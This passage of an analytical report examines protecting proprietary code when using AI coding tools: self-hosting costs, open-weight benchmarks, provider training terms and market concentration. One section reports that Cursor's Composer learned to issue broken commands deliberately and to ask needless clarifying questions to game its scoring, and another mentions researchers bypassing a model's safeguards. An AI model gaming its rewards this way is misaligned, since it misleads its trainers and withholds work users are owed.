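def block_payment(amount, cards_tried, minutes):
    return amount > 340 and cards_tried / minutes > 0.7
```

After renaming, it becomes:

```python
def f(a, b, c):
    return a > 340 and b / c > 0.7
```

The new version hides the rule's purpose from a casual reader, but it still contains both thresholds and the way the rule combines them, which may be what the company spent years working out. Anyone who knows the code comes from a payments company could probably guess its purpose, especially if other files in the same session describe the product.

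Software can also recognize when differently written code has the same logic. Meeus and colleagues asked language models to judge whether two pieces of code did the same thing. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the best model identified 68 percent of the matching pairs, while methods that compared text identified 26 to 29 percent. The pairs came from the memorization tests and nobody had deliberately disguised the code, but many pairs differed in more than the names they used.

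Stronger obfuscation, such as restructuring the code or adding misleading steps, may hide more from people. But a model has to work out what code does before it can repair it, so obfuscation that prevents this also makes the model's help less useful. Removing sensitive details before sending the code is more reliable. A developer who needs help with the syntax of the payment rule can replace 340 and 0.7 with invented numbers and restore the real ones afterwards. This doesn't work when the developer is asking whether the thresholds are right, because the model then needs the numbers the company wants to protect.

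## What it costs, and what is lost, to run models in-house

Redaction fails when the sensitive part of the code is the part a developer needs help with. An organization can keep that code away from every provider by running an open-weight model on its own hardware, and several strong ones were available by December 2026. These models match hosted ones on some coding tests but trail far behind on long tasks. A typical team would also pay more to run one than to rent a better hosted model.

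### How far open-weight models trail on code

Amazon released Ergo on December 1. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released the weights of its flagship model a month earlier, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on October 29, after three weeks of extra training that raised its coding scores, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

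Amazon (2026) compared all three with leading hosted models. Two of the tests in the table are Amazon's own and use tasks from its businesses. Amazon kept these tasks out of Ergo's training data. Scores are out of 100.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (hosted) | Claude Fable 5.2 (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's software tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
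| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's very long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 |
| DeepSWE (public coding test) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a terminal) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 30.1 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding whole programs) | 23.5 | 24.1 | 12.7 | 68.8 | 63.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work, independently run) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 57.8 | 69.5 | 76.4 |

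Ergo failed about 35% of the tasks on AI SWE, and Opus 5.5 failed about 15%. The gap almost disappears on DeepSWE but is very large on the longest tasks. A company may therefore lose little by running a model in-house if it wants an agent to fix ordinary bugs, but it would lose most of the benefit if it wants to hand over a large project.

Amazon built Ergo and chose the tasks for AI SWE, so that test may overstate Ergo's ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on most of the public tests Amazon reported. These results contradict Mistral's claim that Large 4 is the best open-weight model for coding. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) also places the model behind the best Chinese open models.

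Independent results put Kimi closer to the hosted models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 on its general index in October, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for Fable 5.1. Ergo ranked fourth among open models but 32nd overall on the Agent Arena index, according to *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (EconoTimes, 2026).

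Moonshot's own figures confirm the weakness on large jobs. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026) lists Moonshot's ProgramBench scores as 31.5 for its own model and 65.0 for Opus 5.5. Moonshot had no reason to understate its model's score, and Amazon's tests found an even wider gap. Moonshot also removed cybersecurity data from the model's training so that it could release the weights, which lowered the model's score on an internal test of writing exploits from 90.5 to 81.0 percent. A company may notice the difference if it uses the model to look for security flaws in its own software.

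The lag is shorter than these gaps suggest. On AI SWE, Ergo beat GPT-5.5 (55.3) and Claude Opus 4.8 (40.8), both in use in June 2026. A team that was happy with those models may now find an in-house model good enough.

### What the "tenth of the cost" refers to

The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo achieved its AI SWE score at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5. Amazon says Ergo costs an average of $1.41 per task, which implies about $14 for Opus. The cost per solved task is about $2.20 for Ergo and $16.50 for Opus.

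The cost ratio varies with the work. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents* (Bien), a software developer ran the same podcast-summarizing agent on Opus and Ergo through Amazon's Bedrock service. Opus cost $1.04 and Ergo between $0.21 and $0.35, a three- to fivefold difference. Opus also found 32 working links, compared with Ergo's 20, and asked before including a guest's personal details.

Bien rented both models, so these savings don't show what Ergo costs to run in-house. A company can get the same savings by paying for a hosted version of Ergo.

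### How much hardware a model needs

Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters at a time. This reduces computation but not memory use. Spheron, which rents out GPUs (the processors that run AI models), explains that any token may need any part of the model, so the whole model has to be in GPU memory.

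At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, Ergo about 1,100 and Kimi K3.1 Pro about 2,800. An Nvidia B200 GPU has 192 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them (1,536 gigabytes) can hold Mistral Large 4 or Ergo with some memory left for users' conversations, but Kimi needs two such servers. Mistral also publishes a compressed version of Large 4 that should need about half the memory. Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3* suggests using a current rack of AI GPUs to run the model that Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on.

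### When owning is cheaper than renting

Running a model in-house is cheaper when

*T* × *p* > *H* + *E* + *S*

*T* is the organization's monthly token use in millions, and *p* is the hosted price per million tokens. The monthly costs of running the model in-house are *H* for hardware, *E* for power and space, and *S* for staff. *T* cannot exceed what the hardware can process.

Suppose a company has 200 developers and is considering running Ergo on its own servers. The hosted prices below are real, but the other figures are assumptions that a company should replace with its own.

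- **Usage:** Each developer's agents do ten jobs per working day the size of the login-bug fix, at 130,000 tokens each. The team uses 260 million tokens a day, or about 5.5 billion a month.
- **Hosted price:** Bedrock charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5, and $1 and $3 for Ergo. If 95 percent of tokens are input, the average is $4.80 for Opus and $1.10 for Ergo.
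- **Servers:** Each costs $540,000 and lasts three years, which is $15,000 a month, plus $3,000 for power and space. Each can process 10 million tokens an hour.
- **Staff:** One engineer looks after the system, at $20,000 a month.

If all the work falls within an eight-hour day, the team needs 32.5 million tokens an hour, which requires four servers. The servers and the engineer cost $92,000 a month, and the servers are idle most of the time. The high-utilization case assumes the company also runs automated jobs, such as tests and code reviews, at night and on weekends.

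| | Low utilization | High utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per month | 5.5 billion | 23.4 billion |
| Share of capacity used | 19% | 80% |
| Opus 5.5, hosted | $26,200 | $112,100 |
| Ergo, hosted | $6,000 | $25,700 |
| Ergo, on four own servers | $92,000 | $92,000 |

Owning the servers becomes cheaper than renting Opus at about 66 percent utilization. It never becomes cheaper than renting Ergo, because the servers would have to process almost three times their capacity to break even. A provider can fill one customer's idle hours with another customer's work, which a single company cannot do.

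Spheron reached a similar result for Mistral's models, even though it would gain if more companies ran models themselves. It estimated that a single cluster would break even at between 350 million and 1.6 billion tokens a day, more than the cluster can process, and concluded that self-hosting makes sense "for data control, not for cost." In the example, each server breaks even against hosted Ergo at about 690 million tokens a day, which is within Spheron's range.

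Capacity is the least certain assumption because it depends on the software and on how much text the server can reuse between requests. If each server could process 30 million tokens an hour, two would be enough, at $56,000 a month. At low utilization, that is still more than twice the Opus bill. Hosted providers also discount repeated text, which would make renting even cheaper than in this example.

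At low utilization, the company pays about $65,800 a month more than it would for Opus, or $330 per developer, to keep its code in-house. The payments company might find that reasonable for a fraud-detection algorithm, but it would be hard to justify for code whose loss would do little harm.

The weaker model's failures also cost money. The team runs 42,000 jobs a month. If one job in 20 fails on Ergo but would have succeeded on Opus, and each failure takes ten minutes of a developer's time, the team loses 350 hours a month. At $100 an hour, that is $35,000, more than the Opus bill. A company can estimate its own failure rate by running both models on the same set of old bugs, provided the bugs come from code it is willing to send out.

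### The same weights through different companies

A company that says it uses Kimi may send its prompts to Moonshot in China, rent the model from an American host, or run the weights itself. The model may be identical in all three cases, but a different company receives the prompts in each. Moonshot's own service charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Opus 5.5. A developer who picks that service for the price is also choosing to send code to Moonshot.

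Licences also set different terms for using weights and for selling access to them. Mistral's licence for Large 4 is free unless the user sells model hosting, according to Cornelißen. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, describes similar terms for Kimi K3, under which companies should be able to use it internally without paying but need a deal with Moonshot to sell it as a service. These conditions should rarely matter to an organization that runs a model only for its own staff.

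A product can also contain an open-weight model that its maker hasn't disclosed. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, released a coding model called Composer 2 and disclosed only later that it was built on Kimi. A company that banned Kimi but allowed Cursor would have been using a model derived from Kimi without knowing it.

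### Who has adopted open-weight models, and why

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. These companies are examples and do not show how common such use is.

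Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One runs an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. Both companies said they had paid nothing to a Chinese developer, so this kind of adoption would not appear in sales figures.

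Airbnb and Anysphere mostly cite price and performance as their reasons for using Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap", and Anysphere said Composer 2 performed about as well as leading American systems at a lower cost, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Customization also matters, since Airbnb trained its summarizing model further for the task. The House committee chairs acknowledged in their July letter to DoorDash that Chinese models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customization, as quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

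Nobody in these accounts gives confidentiality as a reason. Airbnb runs Qwen on a US service provider's infrastructure, not on its own machines, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). These companies are therefore not evidence that businesses are bringing AI in-house to protect secrets.

The low price also doesn't necessarily contradict the break-even example, because the work is different. Summarizing support calls is simple and repetitive, so a small model may do it well, and Airbnb can run it at high volume all day. Traffic from engineers in one or two time zones is much less steady.

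Evidence that companies choose in-house models for confidentiality comes mainly from sellers. Amazon says its customers like the control that open weights give them over where a model runs and how they adapt it. A possible exception is an aviation company, studied by Khojah and colleagues, that runs its own chatbot and restricts access to it by security clearance. Companies with the most to protect are probably the least likely to describe their systems, so public examples may understate this motive.

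### The security objection to Chinese models

When the House inquiry began, lawmakers worried about American companies sharing large amounts of data with AI companies in China, Semafor reported. That worry applies to companies that use Moonshot's or DeepSeek's hosted service, but much less to those that run downloaded weights, which are a file of numbers and cannot send anything by themselves. The committees accepted in November that companies are much less likely to send user data directly to China if they run the models in the United States, according to IANS.

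Data can still leave if the software around the model contacts an outside service, or if an agent with internet access does something unexpected. A company can prevent most of these leaks by blocking outgoing connections from the machines that run the model. The same precaution makes sense for Ergo or Mistral Large 4.

The committees' other objections apply wherever the data goes. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee said that Chinese models manipulate some answers and suppress others. In their November report, they add that a model's behaviour and security may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. For a coding team, the danger would be that a model writes subtly insecure code in rare circumstances. Blocking the network would not prevent that, so the company would have to review the code, as it should with any model.

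The chairs also compare Chinese models to Huawei equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but replacing an American model would take about as long, so the estimate is evidence that models in general are hard to replace. A stronger reason for caution is that the chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, so a government contractor that adopts one could have to remove it even if nothing goes wrong.

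The report also describes break-ins at several South Korean financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Those attacks show what criminals can do with capable open-weight models, but they aren't evidence that a company becomes less safe by running the same model for its own work.

Since December, organizations that want to avoid Chinese models have had a better alternative in Ergo. It scored higher on AI SWE than any Chinese model that Amazon tested, although Kimi still led on most public tests. The House report appeared 11 days before Ergo, so its finding that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight model may already be out of date.

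### Losing access to a hosted model

A provider or a government can cut off access to a hosted model. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to disable both models for every customer, including Americans, because it could not check nationality in real time.

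According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the finding minor because weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a first group of US organizations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products worldwide on July 1. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft were promised only that it would return there "as quickly as possible".

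The restored service also behaved differently. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A team that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would have needed to retest it.

Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes several European politicians who compared AI to infrastructure that a foreign government can unplug. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the "kill switch" as no longer a hypothesis. The directive proves that the US government can cut off foreign companies within hours, but the practical damage was probably small because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and every other Claude model kept working.

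For most organizations, the sensible response is to keep a tested fallback, such as an older hosted model. Another American provider's newest model is a less reliable choice because it could be restricted too. The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

Downloaded weights give stronger protection because nobody can disable them remotely, but they secure only the current version. The House report says that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, and a developer can put future releases under stricter terms or stop publishing weights. A company could store the weights and rent machines to run them only in an emergency, which would cost far less than owning four servers. It would have to rehearse the switch, because many other customers would want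 the same machines on the same day.

### Options between hosted and in-house

Some companies can divide the work between in-house and hosted models. Suppose a tenth of the 200 developers' tasks involve code that must stay inside the company. One server could handle those for $38,000 a month, including the engineer, while Opus handled the rest for about $23,600. The total, about $61,600, is a third less than running everything in-house, and the team keeps the stronger model for most of its work. The saving depends on developers or software sorting the tasks correctly.

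A company can avoid buying GPUs by renting them in an isolated cloud account and running an open-weight model on them. It can switch them off at night so that it doesn't pay for idle hardware. Unless the company uses protected hardware, the cloud provider could in principle still read the code.

In a third arrangement, an AI developer installs a closed model on the customer's own machines. Mistral offered this for Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. The company did not publish the weights, but customers could run the model in their own environment with four or more GPUs (Willison, 2025, *Medium is the new large*). Google announced in 2025 that customers could run Gemini in their own data centres. Press reports suggest that Apple has a similar arrangement for Claude.

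Installing a developer's proprietary model on the customer's own machines would suit a bank that wants a strong model and cannot let prompts leave its premises. The arrangement is harder for the developer, which has to put its most valuable asset on machines it doesn't control. The developer will therefore want technical or contractual protection against copying, and may ask for usage reports or remote access for maintenance. A customer should check what data those would send, since a diagnostic log that contains prompts would defeat the purpose. The customer also depends on the developer for updates and may receive new versions later than hosted customers do.

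### Security work that moves to the customer

A company that runs its own model has to do the security work a provider would otherwise do. It must patch the software that serves the model, control who can use the model, and decide whether to keep prompts. If it keeps them, it could accidentally leave them in an open database, as DeepSeek did.

An organization that runs models in-house also loses the provider's monitoring, which Anthropic used to catch several attackers using stolen credentials. The organization can record which account sent each request and look for unusual volume or odd hours, but someone has to read the alerts, including on weekends, and the example's single engineer cannot do so alone.

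The company also needs to check the files it downloads. Anyone can alter open weights and publish them under a similar name, so the company should download from the developer's own page, compare the files against published checksums and record the version. A checksum can confirm that the file is the one the developer released, but not how the model behaves, so the company also has to test the model on its own tasks before each upgrade.

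An in-house agent that can read every repository may show a junior developer code that the developer's own account could not open. The agent should therefore run with the permissions of the person who started it. Those permissions are not enough to protect restricted code that the company used to fine-tune the model.

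## What the restrictions leave AI developers to train on

An organization that runs a model in-house gives AI developers nothing to train on, and business terms for hosted models normally rule out training on customer data. AI developers therefore get examples of programmers at work from individual plans and from businesses that agree to share data, and they create or buy substitutes.

The table shows when four companies may train on what their users send.

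| Company and date of terms | Individual plans | Business plans | How a business can agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, from April 24, 2026 | Yes, unless the user opts out | No | No method announced |
| Anthropic, from October 8, 2025 | If the user allows it | No | An administrator joins a sharing program |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Yes, unless the user opts out | No | An API account's owner turns on sharing |
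| Cursor, June to November 2026 | If Privacy Mode is off | If Privacy Mode is off | The organization leaves Privacy Mode off |

### GitHub's change of April 24, 2026

GitHub used to state that it did not train on data from any Copilot plan, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings since interaction data from GitHub Copilot Free/Pro/Pro+* (2026). In March 2026, it announced that from April 24 it would train on interaction data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opted out. Interaction data consists of the prompts, outputs, code snippets, surrounding context and feedback from a person's use of an AI tool. The change did not affect Copilot Business or Enterprise. Students and teachers with free Pro accounts are also exempt, according to Heise's *Only with opt-out*.

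GitHub may collect the suggestions a user accepted or modified, the code sent to the model, and the code around the cursor. It may also collect comments, documentation, file names, the repository's structure, how the user navigates it, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Heise reports that GitHub filters out API keys, passwords and personal data before training.

GitHub promises not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the copies it stores. But it may train on code that Copilot processes while someone is working in a private repository. In the login-bug example, GitHub could not train on the stored authentication file, but it could train on any parts of the file that Copilot sent to the model during the fix.

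A separate exclusion covers interaction data from enterprise-owned repositories. As worded, it applies even if an employee uses a personal plan to work in such a repository. It presumably would not apply if the employee copied the same code into their own repository.

GitHub may share the data with its affiliates, including Microsoft, which may use it to develop AI. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* adds that a user's opt-out also applies to the affiliates. The announcement says that GitHub will not share this data with outside AI model providers. The terms more precisely rule out sharing it for those providers' "own independent training". Copilot offers models from Anthropic and others, so some prompts must reach outside companies to be answered.

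Users who do not opt out grant GitHub and its affiliates a licence to train on their inputs and outputs. If they later opt out, GitHub stops collecting data. They can ask it to delete personal data it already has, but deletion does not undo past training. In Europe, GitHub relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent but gives people a right to object.

Some users complained that the opt-out applies to a whole account rather than to single repositories, according to Heise. This is a problem for freelancers, who cannot share work on a hobby project without also sharing work on clients' code. Other users thought they should at least get a discount for improving a product that GitHub sells.

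GitHub justified the change by citing results from using data from Microsoft, its parent company. It had built its first models from public data and hand-crafted code samples, then added interaction data from Microsoft employees over the past year. It reported "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, but published no figures. Acceptance rates are also an imperfect measure, because a programmer may accept a suggestion that later turns out to be wrong.

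### Anthropic's and OpenAI's individual plans

Anthropic made a similar change in 2025. Until then, it did not by default train on code or prompts sent to Claude Code. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, it asked everyone on the Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether to allow training, including on Claude Code sessions. Existing users had until October 8, 2025 to choose, and after that they could not continue using Claude until they did.

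The setting applies only to new or resumed sessions, so an engineer who allows training and then reopens an old debugging session may make its contents available for training. Anthropic will not use a conversation in future training if the user deletes it.

Feedback is subject to different rules. Anthropic promised in an older version of its data-usage page not to train generative models on feedback from Claude Code. By May 2026 it had removed that promise and said it may use reports sent with the feedback command to improve its products and services. Claude Code also sometimes asks users to share a transcript after they rate a session. Anthropic promises not to train on those transcripts, which a developer could easily confuse with feedback reports.

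OpenAI trains on individual ChatGPT and Codex use by default. Users can opt out, but if they then rate an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. The ChatGPT opt-out also does not change a separate Codex setting for training on "full environments", presumably the files and tools available to the agent during a task.

### What businesses get for sharing

OpenAI offers some API customers free tokens in return for data. An organization's owner could share traffic from all projects or only selected ones, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* as it stood in September 2026. Eligible organizations received up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones, or a quarter of those amounts in the lower usage tiers. Enterprise customers and those with zero data retention could not take part.

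Seven login-bug fixes use about a million tokens, although the offer excludes tool use, which coding agents depend on. At $4.80 per million tokens, the average price for Claude Opus 5.5 in the break-even example, the offer would be worth about $5 a day. OpenAI's prices differ, but this is clearly too little to persuade a large company to share its code.

OpenAI also tells participants not to include sensitive, confidential or proprietary information. If they comply, the program gives OpenAI examples of how businesses use its models but none of the code that companies most want to protect.

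Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes a narrower arrangement that covers only Claude Code sessions. As of November 2026, Anthropic informs all members when an administrator enrols their organization. It stores the sessions for up to two years, even if the organization leaves the program sooner. The document mentions no payment or discount.

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, also lets a company agree on behalf of its employees, who then cannot change the setting. Contractors and clients' engineers working in such a company have reason to ask about this, since the company's decision may cover their own code.

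### Why interaction data is useful

A repository contains the code a team kept, but usually not the suggestions it rejected or the reasons for rejecting them. Suppose an agent's first fix for a login bug passes the tests but logs some users out. The developer objects, the agent tries again, and the developer changes two lines of the second attempt before saving it. The repository will contain only the final version. A model can learn much more from the interaction data, which will contain a plausible mistake, the developer's objection to it, and a correction.

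JetBrains similarly distinguishes anonymous usage statistics, which show which features people use, from detailed data such as edit histories, prompts and responses, which show where the AI succeeds or fails. Anthropic explained its 2025 change to its consumer terms by saying that debugging with a model "offers valuable signals" for later models, as quoted in Feedbagel's *Anthropic Updates Consumer Terms to Allow User Data for AI Model Training*.

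The code editor Cursor has published the most detailed account of how this works. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe training its coding model, Composer, with reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model to earn higher scores. The scores come from users' behaviour:

1. Cursor gives users a version of the model and collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
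2. Software turns their reactions into scores, such as whether an edit stayed in the code.
3. Cursor adjusts the model's parameters and tests the new version for faults.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again. A full cycle takes about five hours.

In a comparison between versions, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. If the first figure is a relative change, a rate of 70 surviving edits per 100 would rise to about 71.6. These gains are modest, but a company that can repeat the cycle several times a day may still accumulate a substantial advantage.

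The method works best with sessions from the version of the model that Cursor is training, so an archive of old business prompts would be less useful than live traffic. It also needs large batches because users' reactions are noisy, so a handful of consenting companies might not supply enough data.

Training on users' reactions can also teach a model unwanted behavior. Cursor originally discarded sessions with invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue a broken command on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor had to correct the scoring in both cases.

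### Cursor's terms and its sale to SpaceX

Cursor may train on a customer's work only when Privacy Mode is off. In June 2026, its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allowed the company to store and train on codebase data, prompts, code snippets and editor actions when the mode was off. This policy is broader than GitHub's because it has no general exception for private or company-owned repositories.

Cursor has changed the page several times since. In July, it removed the names of the outside companies that run models for it and added a reference to SpaceXAI, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to terms. In late August, ConductAtlas recorded that Cursor had removed two sentences about embeddings, the numerical representations of code that Cursor uses for search.

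In November, Cursor's *Privacy and data* stated in one place that Privacy Mode was on by default for all teams and in another that it was on by default for Enterprise teams. Administrators can enforce it, and a company on a smaller plan should do so rather than rely on the default. The page also covers Grok Bot, a newer assistant. Cursor does not say whether Privacy Mode prevents xAI from training on Grok Bot data, only that the product has "its own data flows".

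Cursor began working with SpaceX on model training in April 2026, and SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on August 14 (Cursor, 2026). SpaceX had merged with xAI in February. On November 30, SpaceX renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build (Ehsan, 2026), which is also the name of the xAI terminal tool that uploaded whole repositories in July. An approved-tools list that says only "Grok Build" may now refer to either product.

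The deal valued Cursor's maker at $60 billion. PitchBook (2026) argues that SpaceX was paying for Cursor's model, its distribution and its "data flywheel", in which more users produce more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. That is an analyst's opinion, but Fortune (2026) quotes SpaceX as saying in June that it had been training a model jointly with Cursor for months.

It is less clear which users' data went into that training. Autobound (2026) relays a claim that SpaceX disclosed training a Grok model on anonymized Cursor workflow data, but this second-hand account does not establish which plans the data came from. In *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving*, Onyx Digital asks whether the data included code or usage records from paid enterprise plans.

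Some of Cursor's own staff were worried too. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before Grok Bot's August launch. The investigation suggests that people inside the company could not immediately rule out that confidential data had reached a training set, but it does not prove that any did. A customer looking at a Privacy Mode switch would know much less than Cursor's staff did.

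### What developers can use instead

AI developers can use their own employees' work without asking customers. Microsoft's staff already supply interaction data to GitHub, and GitHub planned to add data from its own staff. This data may be the closest available replacement for data from business customers, because Microsoft's engineers work on proprietary code in a large company. But they also use Microsoft's tools and conventions, which may differ greatly from those of a hospital or a bank.

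Specially built tasks are another substitute. According to Jackson and colleagues, developers train models like Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, where the model works on a copy of a codebase and software checks the result without a user present. *Cursor Composer 2.5 Explained* describes one such task, in which Cursor deletes a feature from a working codebase and the model must rebuild it so that the original tests pass. It reports that Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2.

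Tests can show that the rebuilt feature works, but not whether a colleague would find the code easy to maintain. Jackson and colleagues consider the user the hardest part to simulate, so Cursor adds real sessions.

An AI developer could also license or buy private code. The owner's permission would settle the main legal question, but the developer would still need to check for components the owner had licensed from others and for customer records in test files. The repository of a failed company might contain years of bug reports, reviews and abandoned attempts. Private code obtained this way would be realistic, but it would not include a record of how programmers reacted to a model's suggestions.

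Paying contractors for samples of past work would be riskier. A contractor may have written the code, but the former employer usually owns it, and a confidentiality agreement normally continues after the job ends. If an engineer left the payments company and submitted its fraud module as a sample, removing the company's name would still leave the thresholds and logic in place. An AI developer that knew, or should have known, that the engineer had no right to disclose the module could face a trade secret claim itself.

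The payments company would have little chance of noticing, because its zero data retention (ZDR) agreement and network monitoring cover what current employees send to a provider, not a file that a former employee kept at home. An AI developer can reduce the risk by paying contractors to write new code or by requiring written permission from the code's owner. A contractor's own assurance is weaker than the owner's permission because the contractor wants to be paid.

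Training terms cover only what customers send, so they give no indication of how much code AI developers obtain from sellers or contractors.

### Does corporate caution starve AI developers of data?

The companies' behaviour suggests they want more interaction data than they have. GitHub abandoned a promise that covered every plan, Anthropic changed its consumer terms, and OpenAI gives away tokens in exchange for data. By default, business terms exclude much of the work that would be most useful for training a professional tool.

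Still, the restrictions do not starve AI developers of training data. In Amazon's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 solved about 85 percent of software tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses, which Anthropic presumably had not trained on. Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, also competes with those of much larger developers. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it outperformed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at lower reasoning settings on an independent index of coding agents. Cursor had user data that some rivals lacked, but it also relied heavily on artificial tasks, so this result does not show how much the user data contributed.

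The restrictions could still make models worse at particular kinds of work. Data from individual plans probably contains a larger share of hobby projects, freelance jobs and small new applications than data from business plans, and less work on 20-year-old banking systems or internal frameworks that only one company uses. If so, models would learn less about how engineers correct mistakes in those systems. This is an inference from who buys each plan. GitHub's results from Microsoft do not test it, because GitHub did not compare Microsoft's data with an equal amount from individual users.

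A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one on sessions from consenting companies and the other on the same number of sessions from individual plans. Researchers could then compare them on private company tasks that neither had seen. If the copy trained on company sessions did much better, that would mean the restrictions make models substantially worse at this work, and AI developers would have a reason to offer businesses more than a few dollars' worth of tokens.

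Company code also reaches individual plans when employees use personal accounts for work, which monitoring vendors find is common. Anthropic and OpenAI apply their training rules by account, so a personal plan's rules also cover an employer's code. GitHub's exclusion for enterprise-owned repositories gives some protection based on who owns the code.

This could affect the training data. Suppose programmers run 10,000 coding sessions, and 40 percent of the sessions on individual plans come from people who have opted out of training.

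| | All sessions | On an employer's code | Available for training | Available, on an employer's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business plans | 7,000 | 7,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Individual plans | 3,000 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 720 |

The restrictions keep 91 percent of the sessions on employers' code out of training, but the remaining 9 percent make up 40 percent of what the AI developer may use. An AI developer could therefore lack most professional work and still have a lot of code whose owners never agreed to share it.

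GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish how much of their training data comes from employers' code. They may be unable to measure it, since a file on a personal account often does not show who owns it.

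## Concentration of sensitive material and ways to check a provider

Besides training on the material it receives, a provider can lose it to a thief, hand it to a court or use it to compete with the customer. The more customers a provider has, the more companies one such event can harm. By late 2026, most business spending on hosted models went to two AI developers.

### How concentrated business use is

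Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reports in *2026* (2026) that Anthropic received 55 percent of what companies spent on model APIs, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. It also reports that the combined share of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from 67 to 86 percent in a year. In contrast, a survey by a16z, an investor in OpenAI, puts OpenAI's share of spending at about 56 percent (*Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*).

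Bias may not fully explain why the two investors disagree about which company leads, because a16z apparently conducted its poll before most of Anthropic's growth in 2026. The 100 executives it polled, all at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, expected 89 percent of their 2026 spending to go to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The two investors agree that only a few companies share the market.

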